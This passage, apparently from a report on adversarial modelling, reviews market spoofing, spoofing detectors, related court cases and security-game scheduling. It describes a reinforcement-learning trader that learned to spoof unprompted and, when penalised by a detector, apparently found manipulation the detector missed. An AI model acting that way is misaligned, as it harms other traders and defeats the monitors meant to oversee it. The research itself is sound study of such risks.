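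Spoofing can continue even after all traders have adapted, because many of them still do better by reading the order book than by ignoring it. This conclusion depends on the eleven strategies the researchers considered, and they acknowledge that other strategies could overturn an equilibrium. They also approximated a market of 65 traders with a five-player game.

### Reading only part of the book

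Traders can read part of the order book instead of all or none of it. Wang and colleagues tested a market in which the exchange hides the best one, two or four prices on each side. A manipulator then has to place false orders further from the best price, where they have less effect, and can't easily see how many honest orders are ahead of them.

In the market where the value changed little and traders' private estimates were poor, hiding one price on each side stopped the spoofing. The manipulator had previously spoofed in every run, but now did better by trading honestly. The other traders' total gains rose by about 0.4%. In the market where the value changed sharply, hiding four prices made the book so uninformative that everyone stopped reading it, and total gains fell by about 5%. Using small test orders to uncover the hidden prices usually cost the manipulator more than it gained.

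Traders can also protect themselves without help from the exchange, by ignoring only the orders at prices where false orders usually sit. Traders who read the order book learned most from the best bid and ask, and lost little by ignoring the orders just behind them. When they ignored the right price level, the false orders had almost no effect on the market. A manipulator who found out which level they ignored could move to another one, but false orders further from the best price were less profitable, so the defence can reduce the manipulator's profit even when it doesn't stop the manipulation.

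### How often a real order book could be misled

Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, estimated how easily a false order could move the price of Bitcoin on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. They trained a small neural network to predict how the price will change in the next second, given the size, timing and distance from the market of recent orders. For each new order, they then asked whether a manipulator could have profited from it. For a large buy order, for example, they compared two predictions:

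- the average outcome for someone selling $100 of Bitcoin without the order
- the average outcome for the same seller if they had placed the order as a spoof, including the risk that someone accepts it.

If the second outcome was better, they labelled the order suspicious. They applied this test to 88 million orders placed over four days in December (the paper gives the year as both 2022 and 2024). Of the 8.6 million orders worth at least $4,500, 31% were suspicious.

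The 31% is best read as an estimate of how often someone could have misled the market a little, not as the share of large orders that were spoofs. The data don't identify traders, so Fabre and Challet couldn't check whether whoever placed a suspicious buy order was also selling. An investor who simply wants to buy Bitcoin slightly below the current price could place the same order. The test also counts any expected gain above zero, however small. In the second after a large suspicious order, the price moved in the order's favour by an average of 0.15 basis points (0.0015%), compared with 0.05 basis points after other large orders.

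The suspicious large orders were on average 7.45 basis points from the best price, compared with 4.06 for the others, and almost none were at the best price. Fabre and Challet take this as support for their method because it matches earlier findings about spoofers. They also use it to question models, such as those of Cartea and co-authors, that consider only the imbalance at the best price. But the method accounts for the risk that someone accepts the order, which is highest near the best price, so it would tend to pick out distant orders even if nobody were spoofing.

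The paper also suggests that a manipulator could place a false order in one market and profit in another. Large Bitcoin orders changed the network's predictions for Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, much more reliably than the reverse. False Bitcoin orders could therefore still mislead an algorithm that ignored the Ethereum order book but followed Bitcoin. The evidence for this is thin, because the researchers averaged only ten moments for each combination of order size and distance.

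### Programs that discover spoofing by themselves

A trading program can learn to spoof even if nobody wants it to. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) presents an early model of this using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and repeats those that earn a reward. The model assumes that false orders attract other traders, so it can show only that a profit-seeking program would use them if they worked.

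Byrd (2022, *Learning Not to Spoof*) put a learning program in a simulated market where other traders could react. The market had 1,000 traders who relied on their own valuations and ten fast traders who predicted prices from imbalances in the order book. The program's reward was its trading profit, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. It could buy, sell, place buy orders slightly below the best bid, cancel them, renew them or wait. After ten simulated days of training, it had learned to spoof, though nothing in its instructions mentioned manipulation.

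Byrd compared this program with one that could only buy, sell or wait, and with one that lost part of its reward when a spoofing detector detected spoofing. The table gives average profits in dollars.

| Learning program | Its own profit | Order-book readers | Fastest reader | Traders with random prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't place or cancel waiting orders | 405 | −1,776 | 2,123 | 59 |
| Unrestricted | 61,764 | −756,587 | −214,718 | 10,510 |
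| Penalised by the detector | 19,987 | −86,130 | −10,882 | 1,268 |

As in Wang and Wellman's market, the manipulation hurt traders who read the order book and slightly helped those who ignored it. The fastest trader reading the book made money until the program learned to spoof. The unrestricted program also had occasional catastrophic losses, which Byrd says probably happened because other traders filled its false orders.

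The program's short list of possible actions made spoofing easier to discover. Byrd had already checked that a hand-written spoofing strategy could make money with those actions, so the program only had to find the right order. A program with thousands of possible actions might take much longer to discover spoofing, or might find a different trick.

Byrd concludes that the penalised program learned to make money without spoofing, but there is reason to doubt this, because the readers lost nearly 50 times as much to it as to the program that couldn't place waiting orders. Byrd counts behaviour as spoofing only if the detector responds to it strongly, so the program may have found a way to mislead the readers that the detector didn't recognise. Byrd acknowledges that such a penalty can only discourage what the detector can recognise.

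### Language models as traders

Nandi and colleagues tested whether AI models that follow written instructions would manipulate a market. They gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordinary trading tasks in 1,680 simulated sessions and checked their orders against rules for detecting spoofing and other misconduct. Neither model triggered a spoofing rule. Every alarm came from a model accidentally trading with itself, which Sonnet did in 10 of 30 sessions when it had no reminder about conduct and no automatic checks on its orders. When the researchers asked Sonnet to design a spoofing strategy that would evade the rules, it refused in all 240 rounds.

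The study tested the models only as possible manipulators, so it doesn't show whether false orders would fool them. The models checked the order book once a minute, so they would almost certainly miss spoofing as brief as one alleged case that Wang and colleagues describe, which lasted 0.6 seconds. They would still be exposed to false orders that stay in the book longer, and to price movements caused by faster algorithms that had been misled.

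### Detectors and manipulators who adapt

Honest traders cancel orders because prices change, so a cancellation alone is not evidence of spoofing. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which traders cancelled 95% of their waiting orders on Nasdaq, half of them within a second. A detector has to tell honest traders apart from people who never meant to trade.

Researchers have few confirmed cases of spoofing to train detectors on, so they often simulate them. Lin and Yang (2025), in *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, added artificial spoofing to one day of trading records for Cisco, Tesla and Intel. They spread the false orders over several prices, which makes them harder to spot. The best detector, which used the paper's new training method, found 95% of them, but 60% of its alarms were false. Without that method, the same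 type of network found 73%, and 76% of its alarms were false.

Byrd's detector did far better. In a test on about 520,000 sequences of orders, it missed one of roughly 17,000 cases of spoofing and raised 36 false alarms. But all the spoofing came from variations of one hand-written strategy, run in the same simulator that produced the training data. The simulator also recorded who placed each order, which public market data don't show.

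A detector trained on invented examples of spoofing also relies on assumptions about how manipulators behave, and a manipulator can learn what those assumptions are. In 2020, Wang and Wellman trained a spoofing program and a detector against each other. According to Byrd's summary, the spoofing program learned to disguise itself as a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell, while the detector learned to recognise it despite the disguise. Imitating a market maker should make spoofing riskier, because a market maker's orders have to be close enough to the best price for others to accept them.

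Nandi and colleagues' automated searches also found trading patterns that evaded their fixed rules. A detector trained on examples caught all 2,400 sessions they tested, but it also flagged 15% of the sessions of a large, honest market maker. If an exchange blocked everyone this detector flagged, it would shut out some of the honest orders that make the order book informative.

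## Court cases about outguessing a trading algorithm

An exchange's software can flag suspicious trading, but regulators and courts decide whether it was illegal. Broadly, they let traders learn how an algorithm behaves and profit from it, but they punish some ways of deceiving it. Legal and illegal trading can be hard to tell apart because a trader who knows how an algorithm reacts can trade just to trigger that reaction.

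### Two day traders and Timber Hill's pricing program

In late 2007 and early 2008, two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, separately noticed that price quotes for a few thinly traded Oslo shares moved mechanically. The quotes came from a market-making program run by Timber Hill, part of the US firm Interactive Brokers. The program earned the difference between its buying and selling prices. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, as quoted by Information Age.

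Norway's Supreme Court explained the program's weakness in *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012). The program raised its buying and selling prices after any purchase and lowered them after any sale, however few shares had changed hands. In effect, its behaviour model treated a purchase of ten shares as as strong a sign of demand as a purchase of a thousand.

The traders exploited this in three steps, shown here with invented numbers. Suppose the program offers to buy at 99 kroner and sell at 101, and raises both prices by 1 krone each time someone buys.

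1. The trader buys 1,000 shares at 101. The program now bids 100 and asks 102.
2. The trader buys 10 shares at 102, another 10 at 103, and so on up to 106. These 50 shares cost 5,200 kroner and push the program's bid up to 105.
3. The trader sells all 1,050 shares back in three lots of 350, at 105, 104 and 103 as the program lowers its bid.

The trader buys the shares for 106,200 kroner and sells them for 109,200, gaining 3,000. If buying 10 shares had moved the price only a hundredth as much as buying 1,000, the second step would have raised the bid to just 100.05, and the trader would have lost money.

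Larsen and Veiby also ran the scheme in reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price. They had to finish within a few minutes, before another trader could disturb the pattern. Few others were trading. *Robotsaken*, Kjøde's (2010) set of slides on the case, reports that three member firms of the exchange usually accounted for 80 to 90% of the trading in these episodes.

Prosecutors charged Veiby over 42 episodes that had earned him 243,000 kroner before brokerage fees, and Larsen over 30 that had earned him 156,442. The two men averaged between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner an episode and lost money on some. *Norwegian traders convicted for outsmarting US stock broker algorithm* reports that in 2010 the Oslo district court gave Veiby a 120-day suspended sentence and Larsen a 90-day one. The court also confiscated most of their profits. An appeal court acquitted both men in 2011, and the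 Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two in May 2012.

### The Supreme Court's reasons

All five judges agreed that the trading fitted the legal definition of market manipulation. The purchases were real and the traders could lose money on them, but the judges did not accept that as a defence. Many legitimate traders buy shares to profit from a price swing, but Larsen and Veiby made their small purchases to create the swing, and so gave a misleading signal of demand. The judges also found that the resulting prices were artificial, even though they lasted only minutes. The European Union's top court had ruled in 2011 that a price could count as artificial even if it lasted only a second.

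The majority acquitted the men anyway, under a principle of Norwegian criminal law that exempts conduct a statute's wording covers but lawmakers did not mean to punish. Judge Webster, who wrote the main opinion, gave the example of an investor who splits a large order into small ones to hide how much they want to buy. This misleads the market about demand, but investors are not prosecuted for it.

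In several of her reasons, Webster distinguished learning from deceiving. The traders had acted openly and given no false information, and the price moved because of how Timber Hill had programmed its software. Expert witnesses and other market participants regarded the method as acceptable. Traders also ordinarily predict how others will behave and adapt to it. Webster added that a firm may sensibly choose a simple program and accept occasional losses to clever opponents as a cost of doing business. She was reluctant to use criminal penalties to stop other investors from adapting to such a program.

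Webster also relied on the lack of harm to anyone else. The traders usually bought fewer shares than Timber Hill was offering, so the experts believed other traders had no reason to think the price was too low. This reasoning is awkward because she had already found that the same purchases could mislead other traders, since only a trained eye would see what was going on. She reached her conclusion "with doubt".

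Judge Tønder, writing for the minority, thought the traders had no legitimate purpose, since they created false prices only to profit from them. If they wanted to expose a flaw, they could have told the regulator. He also rejected the comparison with taking advantage of an unskilled trader, because a person who kept losing money this way would soon stop. The program could not correct itself, so the scheme continued for months until people noticed. And he doubted that only Timber Hill was affected. A manager at the bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times because swings in one of the shares were moving the prices of the bank's own products.

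The ruling therefore gives only weak support to a general right to exploit trading programs. Tor Henning Rustan Knudsen, who had argued the case for the prosecution, gave a talk a month later, *Robotsaken* (Knudsen, 2012), in which he asked whether traders were now free to manipulate the market when their counterparty was a robot. He answered that courts would have to judge each case on its facts, and listed the possibility of making traders give up their profits without a criminal conviction. The EU has since replaced the directive behind the Norwegian law. *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, a decision by Norway's financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, quotes the new rule, which names algorithmic trading. The rule covers orders that make it harder for others to identify genuine orders and also either send false signals or fix an artificial price.

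### Michael Coscia's decoy orders

The US Congress banned spoofing in 2010 as part of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms. The ban covers anyone who places an order on a futures exchange "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Michael Coscia was the first trader convicted under it, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017), and his appeal produced the first guidance on the ban from a federal appeals court.

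*USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit's ruling on his appeal, describes how Coscia traded over about ten weeks in 2011. In one round, he offered to sell five copper contracts slightly above the market price. His program then placed large buy orders at three rising prices, which made demand look strong, and someone bought his five. The program immediately did the opposite, placing sell orders for 184 contracts so that he could buy five back one price step lower. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated this tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million, or about $3 for each of his more than 450,000 large orders.

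The programmer who built the software testified that Coscia wanted it to act "like a decoy", which he took to mean provoking a reaction from other algorithms. Those algorithms treated large orders as a sign of real interest. One trader told the jury that their firm had lost $10,000 in an hour of trading with Coscia, and another estimated his firm's losses at a few hundred thousand dollars.

Coscia argued that every order was real because anyone could have accepted it while it was open. His lawyers also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and argued that nothing tangible separated his intentions from theirs. The judges found that his intentions did differ, because he meant to cancel his large orders when he placed them.

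Prosecutors could show this because his software treated large and small orders differently. It cancelled the large ones after a set number of milliseconds, as soon as anyone accepted part of one, or once the small order had gone through.

| Exchange | Coscia's small orders filled | Coscia's large orders filled |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Intercontinental Exchange | About 52% | 0.5% |

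Only 0.57% of Michael Coscia's large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. The trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction and the sentence.

Larsen and Veiby wanted Timber Hill to accept their orders, and it did, so they would not have broken this ban and American prosecutors would have needed a different charge. The ban also doesn't require proof that the false orders moved the price, so a trader can be guilty even if the algorithm ignored them. But prosecutors do need evidence of intent, which they can't get from the public order book. Fabre and Challet had the same problem when they tried to identify spoofing in Bitcoin orders. The case against Coscia was unusually strong because he had paid someone to write his intentions into a program.

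### Navinder Sarao and JPMorgan

Navinder Sarao, a British trader, used a program to keep large sell orders a few price steps above the lowest asking price in futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program moved the orders as the market moved, so other traders were unlikely to accept them. He traded this way on 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash", when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, alleged that his orders contributed to the crash. But the CFTC's 2010 joint report with the stock market regulator had mostly emphasized one fund's automated sale of a huge number of futures.

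Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million in the CFTC's civil case. In 2020, after he helped the authorities with other investigations, a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement and the four months he had already spent in jail.

Spoofing can be done without a program, and traders at large banks have done it as well as lone traders. In September 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay about $920 million to settle American investigations into its trading of precious metals and government bonds. This included a $436.4 million penalty, $311.7 million to compensate victims and $172.0 million in surrendered profits. According to the CFTC, the bank's traders had placed hundreds of thousands of orders that they intended to cancel, over at least eight years. The Justice Department agreed to drop its criminal charges if the bank kept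 to the settlement.

### The bait for Ethereum's trading bots

A specific ban applied to the false orders in these American cases, but prosecutors had no such ban to use against the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Prosecutors charged them with fraud for taking about $25 million from automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain where people trade cryptocurrencies.

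The targets were sandwich bots. When such a bot detects a pending purchase, it buys first, lets that purchase push the price up, and then sells at the higher price. This works only if the three transactions occur in that order, so the bot submits them as a bundle. It assumes the purchase is an ordinary one and nobody can change the bundle before it becomes final.

In April 2023, the brothers made both assumptions false. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) recounts from the judge's opinion that they placed eight bait transactions to attract the bots. They also ran validators, the computers that approve each new block of transactions. Most validators use software called MEV-Boost to let specialised firms order the transactions. A go-between called a relay keeps a block's contents hidden until the validator has signed a summary of it.

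The brothers' validator signed a summary in which two important fields were set to zero. The relay didn't check those fields and released the contents, so the brothers could see the bots' trades and swap in their own transactions. In one example from the trial, a bot had paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25 when the brothers interrupted its sequence. The exploit took about 12 seconds.

Prosecutors called this a "bait and switch" and said the brothers had posed as legitimate validators. The defence compared it to "stealing a base in baseball", according to Unchained's *Mistrial declared after MEV brothers accused of $25 million exploit*. In closing, a prosecutor conceded that no law specifically covered blockchain fraud, but argued that lying to people for personal gain was as illegal on Ethereum as anywhere else, ForkLog reports. The jurors repeatedly asked what terms such as "intentional"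 and "misleading" meant. They could not agree on a verdict, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025.

Part of the difficulty was finding anyone who had been deceived. FindLaw notes that two of the three alleged victims had never come forward or been identified. Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* argues that the jurors were really deciding only who, if anyone, the brothers had defrauded, not what had happened.

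Clarke acquitted the brothers of all charges on 16 November 2026, and there will be no retrial. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the person or system receiving it. The zeros in the summary "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never read them. Clarke accepted that the scheme might have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost, but described Ethereum as a "highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports that she also found no misrepresentation in the brothers' transactions, which would include the bait.

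She said she was not deciding whether the brothers had behaved morally or had committed some other crime. An odd consequence of her ruling, for anyone designing such a system, is that the relay's users had less protection from fraud law because the relay trusted the validator without checking anything. If the relay had relied on the two fields, the false values could have counted as fraud.

### What a ban does for a system that assumes honest orders

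An algorithm that reads the order book is safer if false orders are illegal, because the ban changes what manipulators can expect to earn. JPMorgan's settlement gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose a bank expects to make $172 million from spoofing and to pay $920 million if it is caught. On average it gains

172 − 920p

million dollars, where p is the probability of being caught. Spoofing is then unprofitable if p is above about 19%. This leaves out prison sentences and damage to the bank's reputation, which should deter people at lower probabilities. It also assumes that traders weigh up the odds sensibly, although the people at JPMorgan went on for years after Congress had banned the practice.

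The chance of being caught depends on who can identify the traders. A regulated exchange knows which firm placed each order, so it could compare Coscia's large orders with his small ones. On Ethereum, even the victims can remain anonymous. Spoofers can also make their intentions harder to prove, for example by letting other traders accept some of their false orders. Doing so makes spoofing more expensive, which helps honest traders even if no one goes to court.

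Punishment also comes too late to protect an algorithm while it is trading. The Oslo exchange's software raised alarms about Larsen and Veiby in December 2007, but the two traders carried on until March 2008. A jury convicted Coscia four years after his ten weeks of spoofing. A trading firm may eventually get some of its money back, but in the meantime its algorithm has to handle the false orders unaided.

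A ban based on intent may also fail to cover programs that discover spoofing without being told to, as Byrd's did in a simulated market. American prosecutors have to prove that a defendant knowingly placed orders while intending to cancel them, which would be difficult if the owner had only told the program to make money. The European rules applied in the Norwegian case were better suited to such programs. As Norges Høyesterett explained, lawmakers had focused on the effect of a trade because they expected intent to be hard to prove, so a trade could count as manipulation even if the trader didn't intend it.

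## Security schedules planned against a model of the attacker

Airport police have too few officers to guard every entrance all the time. If they patrol on a fixed timetable, an attacker can watch for a few weeks and then strike where nobody is on duty. Since 2007, several security agencies have therefore used software that draws up random patrols. To set how often patrols guard each target, the software needs a model of how an attacker behaves.

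### How a Stackelberg security game works

In a Stackelberg security game, the defender is the leader and commits to a probability of guarding each target. The attacker watches long enough to learn these probabilities, though not where the guards will be on a particular day, and then picks one target. If guards are at target t with probability x_t, an attack there gives the two sides average payoffs of

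U_d(t) = x_t · R_d(t) + (1 − x_t) · P_d(t)

U_a(t) = x_t · P_a(t) + (1 − x_t) · R_a(t)

where d stands for the defender and a for the attacker. R is the payoff a side gets when things go its way and P is the payoff when they don't, so the defender gets R_d and the attacker P_a if the guards are there.

Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, give an example with four targets and two guards.

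| Payoff | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, guard present | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Defender, guard absent | −1 | −2 | −3 | −10 |
| Attacker, guard present | −1 | −4 | −4 | −5 |
| Attacker, guard absent | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Against an attacker who always chooses a best response, the defender should guard the four targets 50%, 33%, 50% and 67% of the time. Every target is then worth 0 to the attacker on average. At target 4, for instance, a two-thirds chance of losing 5 cancels out a one-third chance of gaining 10. The defender can't make all four targets less attractive at once, because this schedule already takes all of both guards' time.

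The attacker now has no reason to prefer one target to another, but the defender loses an average of 0.5 from an attack on target 1 and 4.67 from an attack on target 4. The usual solution, a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour and chooses target 1. Game theorists justify this by noting that if the defender guarded target 1 very slightly less, a perfect attacker would prefer it.

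### Where agencies have used these schedules

The first scheduler, ARMOR, began randomising police checkpoints on the roads into Los Angeles airport in 2007. IRIS has assigned US air marshals to flights since 2009, according to Sinha and colleagues, and PROTECT schedules Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports. PAWS plans ranger patrols against poachers. Its developers tested it in Malaysia and in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park, and rangers made it part of their operations. This information dates from 2018, so some of the four may no longer be in use.

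ARMOR and IRIS assumed a perfectly rational attacker. PROTECT was the first to use quantal response in the field, and the original version of PAWS used a model derived from it that scores targets by their features. Attacks on airports and ports are so rare that researchers can hardly tell from the agencies' records which model is right, so they have mostly tested the models on volunteers.

### Replacing the perfectly rational attacker

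The four-target example shows why designers worried about assuming a perfectly rational attacker. A quantal attacker chooses equally good options equally often, however large λ is, so it would attack each of the four tied targets a quarter of the time. The defender, who expected to lose 0.5, would lose 2.08 on average.

One remedy is to fit λ to data on how people choose and then find the best plan against that attacker. Pita, John and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a method called MATCH that doesn't predict the attacker's mistakes at all, but limits how much they can hurt the defender. If q is the attacker's best target, the plan must satisfy

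U_d(q) − U_d(j) ≤ β · [U_a(q) − U_a(j)]

for every other target j that guards don't cover all the time. With β = 1, a mistake by the attacker never costs the defender more than it costs the attacker. A very large β gives the strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Setting β to 0 gives the same worst-case guarantee as the maximin strategy, which in this example guards target 4 all the time and never loses more than 2 on average.

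The table compares three plans for the example. The last one is tuned to a quantal attacker with λ = 1.

| Plan | Time guarding targets 1 to 4 (rounded) | Defender's payoff, perfect attacker | Quantal attacker, λ = 1 | Attack on target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Stackelberg equilibrium | 50%, 33%, 50%, 67% | −0.5 | −2.08 | −4.67 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 26%, 40%, 53%, 82% | −0.74 | −1.19 | −3.47 |
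| Tuned to λ = 1 | 6%, 46%, 60%, 88% | −0.94 | −1.08 | −2.96 |

Both alternatives lose a little against a perfect attacker but gain much more against an imperfect one. The tuned plan does best if λ is 1, but MATCH does nearly as well without knowing λ.

Pita and colleagues compared the two approaches in an online game in which three guards protected eight gates. Participants saw the payoffs and the exact probability that each gate had a guard, then chose one to attack, and their choices affected their pay. Across 100 games with different payoffs, MATCH did significantly better for the defender in 42 and the quantal plan in 6, with no clear difference in the other 52. In 83 of the games, the quantal model's predictions were statistically incompatible with what participants did.

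A badly chosen λ could explain this, so the researchers fitted a new λ to each of 15 games that MATCH had won. The values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so λ in one game is a poor predictor of λ in another. MATCH still won 8 of the 15 and lost none. Picking only games that MATCH had already won favours MATCH, but the quantal model failed the test of fit in all 15, even with λ fitted to each game.

### Scoring targets by rule of thumb

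Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suspected that the fault lay in the payoffs and not in the random choice. Quantal response assumes that people multiply each payoff by its probability. Nguyen and colleagues assumed instead that people just add up a target's features:

Û_a(t) = w₁x_t + w₂R_a(t) + w₃P_a(t)

This subjective utility replaces the expected payoff in the quantal response formula. The researchers estimated weights of −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15 from ten games played by 33 people. Guarding a target ten percentage points more often therefore deters people about as much as cutting its reward by 2.7 points.

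The new model's predictions were compatible with people's choices in 51% of Pita and colleagues' 100 games. Nguyen and colleagues found that ordinary quantal response's predictions were compatible in 8%, although Pita and colleagues' own test, with almost the same λ, had given 17%. Adding the defender's payoffs to the score didn't help.

They then used the model to plan the defence in 22 games, picked partly because the competing methods recommended different plans. The table shows the number of games in which one plan did significantly better for the defender.

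| Players and targets | Compared with | New model better | No clear difference | Other plan better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 | MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online workers, 8 | MATCH with the new utility and a tuned β | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 | MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 | Plan for a perfectly rational attacker | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Online workers, 24 | MATCH | 8 | 11 | 3 |
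| Online workers, 24 | MATCH, after refitting the weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The paper concludes "emphatically" that modelling the attacker is worthwhile. The evidence is strong when the alternative is a plan that assumes a perfectly rational attacker. Such plans did badly even against current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. The evidence is much weaker when the alternative is MATCH. When MATCH used the same information about people, the gap shrank to five wins for modelling the attacker and three for MATCH.

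The last two rows show how a fitted model can go out of date. The weights from the 8-target games worked less well with 24 targets, and the weight on guarding fell from −9.85 to −15.29 when the researchers refitted it. They could refit because they had 388 new choices to learn from, whereas an airport that has never been attacked has no such data.

### Quantal response as insurance

Quantal response could still be useful to a defender who doesn't believe it describes attackers accurately. Rahman and colleagues argue this for computer networks, where the defender places decoy machines at random to lure the attacker. They compared a quantal plan with a strong Stackelberg equilibrium on simulated networks of 8 and 16 machines with real security flaws. The quantal plan did better in all 144 combinations of the defender's assumed λ and the attacker's actual λ.

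The reason is that a strong Stackelberg equilibrium tends to produce ties like the one in the four-target example. In one 16-machine network, five machines tied. The two plans put decoys on those five in almost the same proportions, but the quantal plan allowed for attacks on all of them.

The benefit there was only 0.03 to 0.49 points, less than 1% of the defender's loss of about 77. The larger gains in the abstract, from 46% to 175%, come from separate tests in which the researchers rebuilt and rescaled the payoffs. The tie matters more when the tied targets differ more for the defender. When Rahman and colleagues rated the same flaws with an older scoring system, the predicted loss under the equilibrium plan was 63, but the actual loss was about 80.

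The study also tested a quantal plan with λ fixed at 2 against 18 simulated attackers. Some were quantal attackers with various values of λ, and others followed different rules, such as picking at random among all targets that are good enough. The quantal plan did better than the equilibrium plan against 12 of the 18 and about equally well against 2. It did slightly worse, by 0.12 to 0.24 points, against the other 4, which concentrated on a single best target. This is good evidence that the defender needn't know the exact form of the attacker's mistakes. But each simulated attacker makes one choice and learns nothing, so the evidence doesn't extend to a model that becomes wrong because the attacker adapts.

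### Attackers who learn from their own results

Poachers return to the same park repeatedly and learn which of their snares the rangers found. Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *A Game of Thrones*, studied this with an online game in which participants hunted hippos in a park of 25 cells. Nine rangers each guarded one cell. A coloured map showed how likely each cell was to have a ranger, and participants chose where to place a snare. The defender started with a maximin strategy. After each round it refitted its model to the participants' choices and changed its patrols, and the same people played again. Five rounds took just over two weeks on average, and about 38 people completed all five for each model.

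Participants changed their choices depending on whether their earlier attacks had succeeded. Existing models used data on which cells people had attacked, but not on whether those attacks had succeeded. Kar and colleagues built a model called SHARP that includes these outcomes, and it protected the animals better than the other models in every round.

Models designed for a single round did worse than SHARP but better than two earlier models designed for repeated games, so modelling repeated play is not enough by itself. One of these two earlier models was the one PAWS had originally used, which allowed for differences among poachers but did not let individual poachers react to their own results.

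Collecting more data did not solve the problem either, because participants in the early rounds saw only a few combinations of animal numbers and ranger coverage. Even many choices revealed little about how they would react to other combinations. SHARP deals with this partly by assuming that people treat similar cells similarly.

The first round also exposed a fault in Nguyen and colleagues' formula. Fitting it to the choices of 48 participants gave ranger coverage a positive weight, which implied that rangers attracted poachers. But the participants avoided the most heavily guarded cells and chose ones with moderate to very low coverage. Kar and colleagues proved that a defender who trusted a positive weight would stop randomising and always guard the same cells. With nine rangers, that would leave 16 cells permanently unguarded, and anyone who watched the park for a few days could learn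 which ones. SHARP avoids the fault by accounting for how people misjudge probabilities.

### Trial runs against passenger profiling

Attackers can also test a security system before they attack. In 1999, US airports introduced CAPS, a program that selected passengers for a thorough search by comparing them with a secret profile of likely terrorists. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) pointed out in *Carnival Booth* that terrorists could defeat the profile without learning what was in it, because passengers know whether they have been searched. A terrorist group could send its members on harmless flights, see who got through without extra checks, and choose one of those people for the attack.

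Suppose that ordinary screening catches an attacker with probability p₁ and a thorough search with probability p₂. If the attacker has a chance s of a thorough search, the chance of getting caught is

p₁ + (p₂ − p₁) · s

An airport with the staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly can pick them at random, giving everyone an 8% chance of being searched. If it instead uses the profile to pick 6% and picks only 2% at random, the chance falls to 2% for anyone who knows they don't fit the profile. Fully random selection does better whenever attackers can use trial runs to get their chance of being searched below the share of passengers the airport can search.

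Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that ordinary screening catches 25% of attackers and a thorough search 75%. If the profile picked out 60% of terrorists who made no trial runs, it would catch about 55% of that group. It would catch only 26% of those who had made enough trial runs to adapt, slightly less than the 29% that random checks would catch.

A single trial run isn't conclusive, because CAPS ranked passengers against others on the same flight, so someone near the cut-off might pass one day and not the next. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's simulations, the profile did worse than random checks once the group required four clean trial runs before an attack. Changing the assumed accuracy of the profile made little difference. The real scores were confidential, so Chakrabarti and Strauss had to guess the distribution of scores for terrorists and for other passengers.

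The group also needs a member who doesn't fit the profile. If the program picks out each member independently with probability 60%, it has a 92% chance of missing at least one person in a group of five. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, question the assumption of independence, since intelligence services that know about one member may be able to identify others.

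They also argue that trial runs can put attackers off. In their example, a lone terrorist will attack only with at least a 25% chance of success. The profile picks out this person with probability 60%, ordinary screening misses the weapon 80% of the time, and a thorough search misses it 15% of the time. Without a trial run, the overall chance of success is

0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%

so the attack goes ahead. After a trial run that leads to a thorough search, the terrorist knows that the real chance is only 15% and gives up. A successful attack then requires a clean trial run first, which lowers its probability to 0.4 × 80%, or 32%.

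This result depends on the terrorist working alone. If the numbers stay the same but the group has a second member, whom the program judges independently, the group's chance of finding someone the program misses rises to 64%. The chance of a successful attack rises to 51%, which is higher than it would be without trial runs. Martonosi and Barnett say that other numbers can produce the deterrent effect for groups too. Which effect is stronger depends on the group's size and how much risk it will accept, and an airport can't easily find out either.

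Both papers recommend improving the ordinary screening that every passenger goes through. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's example, raising its success rate from 25% to 40% means random checks catch 43% of attackers instead of 29%. Attackers can't use trial runs to get around this improvement, because no one is exempt from ordinary screening.

### Attackers who see only part of the schedule

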